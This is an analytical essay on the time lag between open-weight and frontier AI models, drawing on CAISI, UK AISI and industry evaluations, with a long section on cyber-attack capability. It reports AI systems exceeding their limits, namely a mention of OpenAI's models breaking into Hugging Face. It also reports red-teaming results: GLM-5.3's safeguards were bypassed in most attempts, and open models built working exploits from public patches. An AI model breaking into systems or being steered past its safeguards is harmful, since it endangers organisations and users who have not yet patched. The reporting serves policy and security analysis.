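A better objection is that outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, or check whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI also has a national interest in the result, because it belongs to the department that promotes American industry. In December 2025, it reported on an evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that measured how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points as well as how capable it was.

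Both points have good replies. Keeping questions private is the best protection against contamination, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It is also unclear which way national interest would bias the results, since an agency that wanted more money or tighter export controls might prefer to exaggerate China's progress.

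An estimate is better supported when evaluators with different interests agree on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. SemiAnalysis had paired the same two models using its own tests. However, yaroslavvb's match with GPT-5.4 would make the lag a little over three months, though it used a version of the Intelligence Index with less private material.

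Much of the fall from eight months to six probably comes from a change in CAISI's tests rather than from rapid progress. By July the agency had dropped ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which V4 Pro did worst against Opus 4.6, and added a second cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within the margin of error of each other in software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 was noticeably better only in cybersecurity, where it scored 39 per cent against V4 Pro's 32 on the one test that both took.

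Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far one model trailed the frontier on tests that gave a lot of weight to unfamiliar puzzles and long technical tasks. It is too long for open-weight models in general, even based on CAISI's later evidence.

### Short tasks and long attacks

In July, UK AISI published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cybersecurity. It evaluates GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 separate tasks, the easiest suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest requiring an expert, with five attempts at each. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts an attack from beginning to end. The main range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

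| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Long simulated attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI summarized this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the frontier of cyber ability, so a model that falls short of it on long attacks is more than seven months behind. Even the five-month figure for short tasks may be too low, because Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4 Pro's result between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which is three months older than Opus 4.5.

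The longer lag on extended attacks is weaker evidence because UK AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks. UK AISI also could not tell why the models got stuck. They may have lacked the skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a plan going for that long.

UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It did that work internally, so outsiders can't check how much the gap has narrowed. The gap also narrowed before the frontier's latest jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever seen. No open-weight model it had tested by July was close to them. GLM-5.2 had only matched models from February, so the current lag was already more than five months and growing.

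UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. A full-length run on the main range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If the weaker model sometimes succeeds, the extra runs make its lag shorter at equal cost than at equal token counts.

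### Kimi K3 and a single benchmark

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights, but they could run only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* gives the average score of the leading American models.

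| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress on the 32-step attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3's overall cyber score has a wider confidence interval than any other model's because it comes from ExploitBench alone, which has only 41 tasks. In each task, a model receives a known software flaw and tries to build a working attack on it. With so few tasks, solving none of them is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7 per cent. K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

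A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a benchmark score, but not for the risk that skill at building attacks may not predict skill at other cybersecurity tasks. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were less than 3 points apart on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has a wider variety of problems, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 22 points.

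Neither body converted K3's results into a lag in months, but their scores allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, so a proprietary model had passed K3's level by 23 April, 95 days before K3's weights came out. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6 from February. K3's lag at release was therefore probably three to six months, and Raschka's general figure of 95 days is at the bottom of that range.

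K3 could score less than half as much as the leading models and still be only a few months behind because those models were improving so quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent in April, and by July American models averaged 76 per cent. CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so members of the public could not have used all of that ability, and for them the practical difference between K3 and the proprietary models was smaller.

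The Decoder suggests that K3 might be weaker in cybersecurity than in other areas because Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleges. Those answers would have included little about attacks, since Anthropic's safeguards block requests about them.

The security firm Irregular also tested K3 and, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found it much more reliable on long attacks than earlier open-weight models. K3 made real progress on one set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none. On a harder set, K3 had no confirmed successes either.

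### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 soon replaced K3 as the open-weight model that worried evaluators most. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners access.

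In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October, finding the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

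These results show a large improvement, but GLM-5.3 had still not caught up. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, but trailed the leaders. Barry put the same model's lag at six to seven months, the upper end of what UK AISI had found in July, as one would expect if GLM-5.3 had closed only part of the gap that opened in April.

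### The lag as time to prepare

Government evaluators treat the lag as the time defenders have to prepare. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer improve its safeguards or withdraw it, and anyone can undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Attackers may not need to remove the models' safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that had a plainly malicious purpose, but in CAISI's tests it never refused to build an attack when the request was framed as a technical task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building attacks either. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, though CAISI's findings on the other two models make it more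 believable.

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a head start that defenders used. Anthropic announced the model in April and gave it only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues judged that models with similar abilities were available to everyone by late September, about five months after the announcement.

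After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. In a report listed by Epoch AI on 29 October, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for a web browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix can therefore let attackers catch up before users are protected.

The window also depends on the first open-weight model to reach a given ability, so a defender should plan for the shortest plausible lag rather than the average. On UK AISI's figures, that would be four months. That figure comes from past cases, and open-weight developers could take more or less time to repeat the jump in April.

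Open-weight models also help defenders, which complicates the argument for holding them back. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his view of the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October. His best guess was that more people and money were going into repairs behind the scenes.

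Governments have fewer ways to intervene when models are open-weight. Clark points out that most AI policy assumes a few companies run the powerful models and can control who uses them. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly excludes open-weight models.

### Where a general count is a poor guide

A general lag can overstate or understate the lag in a particular skill. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity. For Kimi K3, the general lag probably understates the cyber lag, which was at least as long as the 95 days Raschka found and could have been nearly twice that.

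Developers can also raise or lower one skill without much effect on a general score. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model on which Raschka based his 93-day figure. The open-weight model with the best general score may therefore be less dangerous, at least until someone retrains it, than one that ranks well below it.

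Raschka's count is an especially weak guide to cryptography, the subject that prompted it. None of the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index covers cybersecurity or breaking encryption. If the Progress Index draws on similar tests, an open-weight model could match Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 and still be unable to find a weakness in a cipher, or it could find one with a far lower score.

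## Release dates and unreleased models

On 30 November 2026, three days before Raschka published his count, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of post-quantum encryption. The results came from an unreleased Claude model. Raschka counts only proprietary models that the public can use, so his frontier excludes this one. Open-weight models may therefore trail the best existing model by much longer than they trail the best public one.

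The other end of the count is also open to argument. Moonshot let people use both of its latest Kimi models online before it published the weights, and a count that stops at online access gives a shorter lag. The two corrections work in opposite directions:

Adjusted lag = lag at release + private lead − online wait

The private lead is how long a proprietary developer had a model at that level before the public release from which Raschka counts. The online wait is how long an open-weight model was available online before its developer released the weights. Only the private lead changes the current lag, because Raschka counts that lag from the proprietary release to today.

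### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented private lead of 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Ordinary customers first got a model comparable to Mythos Preview on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The selected organisations therefore had such a model 63 days before the public, and Anthropic's staff had one up to 105 days before.

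Raschka calculated Amazon Ergo's lag of 175 days from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would also have reached Ergo's score of 323, the lag would be 238 days from Mythos Preview's announcement in April, or 280 days from its first internal use. Fable 5 scored between 323 and 336, since it was the first model to reach Ergo's level but fell short of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337. Mythos Preview may not have reached 323, because it may have been slightly weaker than Fable 5.

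Anthropic had the model before 24 February. It had noticed signs of unusual ability during training, and it spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before giving it to staff. This makes the 280 days a lower bound, but only if the early February version would already have scored 323. That version may have been weaker than the model Anthropic announced in April.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Carbon for a much shorter time, 13 days. It announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to a group of cyber defenders, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. On 10 November, Google made the model generally available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the US, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini 4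 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

Carbon scored 59 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, which had led the index at its launch the day before. But Carbon never set a record under Raschka's rule, because Claude Fable 5.2 came out a day before the public got access to Carbon and still had the highest Progress Index score on 3 December.

If Carbon also led the Progress Index in late October, then for 12 days Raschka's frontier does not include the best model in use outside its developer. The effect on the count is small. An open-weight model that matches Carbon, but could not have matched any earlier proprietary model, will have a lag 12 days shorter than if the count began on 28 October.

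### Leads without a starting date

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag depends on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes problems the company caught while monitoring internal use, so staff were using it before its release. The model's training data runs to June 2026, according to the same document, so Anthropic had the finished model for at most about three months before releasing it.

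That puts Kimi's lag at release between 64 and 156 days, and its current lag on 3 December between 93 and 185 days. The upper ends are unlikely, because a developer needs time to finish training and test a model after collecting the data. Both ranges cover only Fable 5.1, and some other internal model, at Anthropic or elsewhere, may have reached Kimi's score earlier.

The lattice papers give even less evidence. They show that the internal model existed by 30 November, so on 3 December it was at least three days old, plus however long the research and writing took. They don't show how far ahead of public models it was, since Fable 5.2 might have found the same results if Anthropic had given it the same problems and as much computing time.

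Better dates may take time to appear, because developers have commercial and safety reasons to keep them private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still be unable to quantify the lead.

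### Public releases with restrictions

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access would return on 1 July.

Counting from 1 July would cut Ergo's lag from 175 days to 153, provided that no other proprietary model reached Ergo's score in the meantime. Raschka's earlier date fits his rule and is better for judging technical progress, since the export controls did not make the model less capable. But companies could not buy Fable 5 in late June.

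A model can also be public for most purposes and restricted for a few. Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, so it hardly matters to most customers. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while the restricted Mythos 5 performs far better. The public therefore got a new frontier model in June for office work and programming, but not for hacking.

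Restrictions can also lower benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 per cent, according to TechSpot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so on this test Kimi had caught up with both versions.

Counting Mythos 5 could change the lag on the Progress Index. Fable 5 scored at most 14 points below Kimi. If looser safeguards would have raised Mythos 5's score enough to close that gap, a restricted model had reached Kimi's level by 9 June, and Kimi's current lag on 3 December would be 177 days instead of 93. Raschka's figures don't include a published Progress Index score for Mythos 5, so this only shows how sensitive the lag is to counting the model.

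### Online access before the weights

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July, 11 days before it published the weights. SemiAnalysis takes the 16 July date from the company's own posts. Ending the count at online access cuts K3's lag from 95 days to 84 and K3.1 Pro's from 64 to 52.

Moonshot only recently began waiting to release its weights. The company released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on the day it launched the model in November 2025, as TestingCatalog (2025) reported. CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026) describes another joint release in April. Measuring lag up to the release of the weights therefore adds 11 or 12 days for Moonshot's two newest models and nothing for the older ones. As a measure of Moonshot's technical progress, this would understate how much the company had gained on the frontier. Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights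 of GLM-5.3 for two weeks has the same effect.

There are still good reasons to end the count when the weights are released. Until then, Moonshot can change the model, raise its price or cut off a user, just as Anthropic can with Claude. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that K3's weights also came with a technical report and software for running AI agents at scale, so outsiders gained more than cheaper access to the model.

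Strictly speaking, K3.1 Pro was a proprietary model for the 12 days before its weights came out. If it had set a new record during that time, applying Raschka's rule literally would have produced a 12-day lag between the model and its own open-weight release.

### Six lags for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is useful for comparing the choices because both the start and the end of its count could be set earlier. Raschka counts 95 days, from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to 27 July.

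| Start of the count | To online access, 16 July | To release of the weights, 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of a proprietary model at K3's level, 23 April | 84 days | 95 days |
| Mythos Preview offered to selected organisations, 7 April | 100 days | 111 days |
| Early version of Mythos Preview in use at Anthropic, 24 February | 142 days | 153 days |

The lower two rows assume that Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as K3 on the Progress Index. That is likely, since Fable 5 scored higher than K3 and Anthropic considers the two Claude models similar. The last row also assumes that the early February version would have scored that high.

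The last row compares the two companies unfairly, because it measures from Anthropic's internal use to Moonshot's public launch. Moonshot must also have had a working K3 before 16 July. If it had used K3 internally for 42 days before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before announcing it, the lag between the two companies' internal use would be 100 days, the same as the lag from Mythos Preview's announcement to K3's online access.

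Raschka uses public release dates, which anyone can check and which exist for every model on his chart. If he had also counted the time companies held models privately before release, where that was known, the measured lag would have depended partly on which companies disclosed it.

But his rule may become less reliable for tracking the trend. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. If developers restrict their best models more often, the best publicly available models will fall further behind the true frontier, and open-weight models will seem to be catching up even if they are not.

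The 84-day gap is the better figure for a buyer willing to use Moonshot's own service, because it runs between the dates when ordinary customers could start using each model. A buyer that has to keep its data on its own machines must wait for the weights, so the 95-day gap is more relevant.

A forecaster needs to use the same kind of event at both ends. The 100 days from Mythos Preview's first outside users to K3's are the best guide to how quickly Moonshot caught up in ability, because they exclude the delays each company chose to add afterwards. A forecast of when people will be able to download a model has to add the online wait back in. If the starting point is an internal result such as the lattice papers, the bottom right figure of 153 days is the closest precedent, though a single case is weak evidence for a forecast.

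For security planning, the relevant period runs from when defenders first got access to when the weights came out. For general ability this is 111 days, but only the organisations that Anthropic selected had all of that time to prepare. For hacking, K3 is the wrong endpoint, and so is K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing its weights, as Constantin reported. The right endpoint is the date on which an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on cyber tests, which Anthropic's own researchers estimated as late September.

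## Chinese and American open-weight developers

On 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one was 177 days behind. The longer lag applies to buyers that won't use a Chinese model. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) recounts Amazon's chief executive saying that customers want a good open model and worry about long-term dependence on China.

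### How the lead moved to China

Western companies released most of the important early open-weight models. Lambert's timeline of key releases has seven entries from February 2023 to July 2024. Four came from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and one from DeepSeek. Of the eleven entries since then, ten are Chinese models and one is American, OpenAI's gpt-oss of August 2025.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably held the overall lead for only a few months. It scored 86 on SemiAnalysis's tests for that era in July 2024, and DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 set a new high for open-weight models on 27 January 2026. By mid-June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led with 51 on the Intelligence Index in yaroslavvb's data. Kimi K3 came out in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.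 Chinese models are clearly in the lead, but the order of neighbouring ones is uncertain because these results come from different tests.

Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some new Chinese competitors had started building their own models only after DeepSeek's success. Many needed just six months to come close to the best open models.

Håvard Tveit Ihle's team, which compared public and private tests, also repeated its 17-benchmark analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. Excluding other countries' models can only lengthen a gap or leave it unchanged, because no Chinese model can cross a threshold before the first open-weight model does. The gaps before July 2024, when Llama 3.1 was released, became noticeably longer, but later gaps hardly changed. This suggests that from Llama 3.1 onwards, the first open-weight model to reach a given score was usually Chinese or was soon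 matched by a Chinese one. The analysis dates from May 2026, before that autumn's American releases.

### The American return

In mid-October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters. Lambert (2026) called it the strongest American open model by a considerable margin in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. He placed it above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Reflection, another American company, had announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October, but Meta released its model's weights before Reflection did. Lambert wrote that without these two models, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

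Lambert judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half "in many ways", but he gave no measurement. He said American open models had been largely irrelevant to customers who need near-frontier performance and were now relevant, though still behind. Six days later Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online and widened the gap again.

Two more American models followed: Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon compared all four American models with the Chinese leaders, mostly using results from tests it ran itself. The AI SWE benchmark consists of tasks from Amazon's businesses.

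| Model | Country | Released or announced | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench-Science | AI SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | US | 5 October | 42.0 | 4.5 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | Mid-October | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 5 November | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Ergo | US | 1 December | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
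| GLM-5.3 | China | August | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 23 October, weights 4 November | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |

Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on 11 of the 12 tests in the full comparison. It beat Kimi on four, three of which use Amazon's own tasks. Ergo has about a trillion parameters to Kimi's 2.8 trillion, and Amazon found Ergo faster and slightly cheaper per task on AI SWE.

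Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index and Kimi in the low 40s. He placed Inkling 2 Small, the previous American leader, about level with GLM-5.3, in the low 30s. By these estimates, Ergo roughly halved the American deficit to Kimi again, from about 10 points to 4 or 5. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi a score of 46 in October, which makes the remaining deficit closer to 8 points.

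The change is harder to see when the lag is measured in months. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Interconnects* that, before Ergo, American open-weight models had been eight to nine months behind the frontier and Chinese ones four to six. That puts the two countries two to five months apart, with Raschka's figure of three months near the middle of the range. Ergo reduced the American lag to six months, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already reduced the Chinese one.

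Ergo's results strengthen the case that American developers now match Chinese scores quickly. Ergo beat GLM-5.3 on nearly every test, which makes it more likely that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first Chinese model to reach Ergo's score. If it was, the American delay at that score was only 27 days.

It is too early to tell whether the American recovery will last. Hardly anyone expected a strong model from Amazon in December, because the company had closed its artificial general intelligence lab in July. Nvidia has announced a new open model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) expects much of Huang's funding for open models to end. Chinese developers will also release new models. In October Lambert expected the next big ones from Z.ai and Moonshot within two or three months.

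### Less computing power and borrowed methods

Scores and release dates show which models trailed and by how long. The causes must be inferred from spending estimates, a few comparable cases and what people in the industry say.

Many open-weight developers have far less computing power than the companies they follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with less computing power can't train such large models or run as many experiments to find out which ideas work. This helps explain why these developers are behind, but it is harder to explain why they are only months behind.

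Epoch AI considers whether poorer open-weight developers could catch up by inventing better methods, copying those of other developers or using frontier models. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps richer developers. Inventing better methods probably doesn't. DeepSeek has produced important ones, but richer companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more.

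Copying others' advances helps developers more. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, other developers built reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Copying also takes time. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes three months, so even a developer that understood a rival's method on release day would be three months behind. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. Either Moonshot had done most of the work before Fable 5.1 came out, or it needed only a shorter run on top of Kimi K3. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 also has 2.8 trillion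 parameters, which makes a shorter run plausible.

Lambert, in *Open models recap*, had expected rising training costs to widen the gap, but by July he thought it was narrowing. He suspected that Chinese developers get more out of each dollar. A Moonshot engineer suggested to him that catching up costs less than advancing the frontier. Lambert also thought that Chinese developers had gained many more chips over the previous six to nine months, through smuggling and data centres abroad. His co-host, Florian Brand, added that they have few customers to serve, which leaves more chips for training. He also thought they were starting to buy training data from outside suppliers, perhaps the same data that American companies had bought earlier at a higher price. Neither man had figures for how much these factors mattered.

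In a conversation quoted by Lambert, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said American developers of open-weight models trail Chinese ones because they are short of talent rather than computing power. He pointed out that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have regularly fallen behind Chinese developers while spending more. Most of the best researchers work at a few large companies, he said, and the rest are spread over a hundred start-ups. He considered Moonshot's staff about as skilled as those of the American frontier companies, though they have less computing power.

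### Distillation and the accusations against Moonshot

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, helps a follower more than anything else Epoch AI considered. It can also be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, which would cost $160,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens.

R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent after being trained on R1's answers, a method called distillation, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks and badly elsewhere. To become good at long tasks, a model usually also needs training by trial and error. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold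 one.

By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which are under US export controls. The article includes no reply from Moonshot.

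Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot put K3 online, so Fable could have influenced the final stages of K3's training but hardly the months before. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

K3 did well in programming and office work but lagged in cybersecurity. The Decoder takes this gap as further support for the allegations, since Claude's safeguards keep most hacking out of its answers.

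But the same pattern could arise without distillation if Moonshot concentrated on the work most customers pay for. Cybersecurity skill also improves with direct training, as Z.ai showed when it had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws. Uneven skills are common among open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, which is not involved in the accusations, scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but far lower on Terminal-Bench-Science. Lambert suggests that such gaps could also arise because improving in many fields at once takes a sophisticated training system, which some open-weight developers may not have.

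K3's profile is therefore compatible with distillation but only weak evidence of it, and we can't use it to estimate how many days distillation took off K3's lag. Records of large numbers of requests from accounts linked to Moonshot would be much better evidence. If Moonshot did have GB300 chips, as it is also accused of, the extra computing power could explain some of the strength that others attribute to distillation.

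The companies' attempts to stop distillation may provide a better test. Anthropic published a post on its defences in October, and OpenAI did the same in November. If the defences work and distillation was a main cause of the short lag, the lag should lengthen. Lambert predicted the opposite in Interconnects in mid-2026, calling distillation "not a panacea" and saying he did not expect changes such as regulation to determine the balance between open and closed models.

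### Decisions about release

Developers can also change the measured lag by choosing when to release a model. Lambert recalls that Chinese companies used to publish their weights within hours or days of finishing training, or about a week at most. American companies often wait much longer. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis assumes for the sake of argument, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

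A company that waits 114 days to release a model while its follower waits a week loses 107 days of measured lead, which is more than Kimi's lag on 3 December. Long waits help explain why open-weight models appear so close, but SemiAnalysis adds that they are not new, so they don't explain why catch-up times have fallen since GPT-4.

The American open-weight lag also depends on whether companies publish their best models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Muse Spark Open was not its best model. Lambert thinks it was probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3. Days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had also launched the proprietary Muse Wonder models, which Lambert considered similar to GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks. If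 Meta had published the Muse Wonder weights instead, an American model might have led the open-weight field in October, and the three-month gap between the two countries might have disappeared without any American company training a better model.
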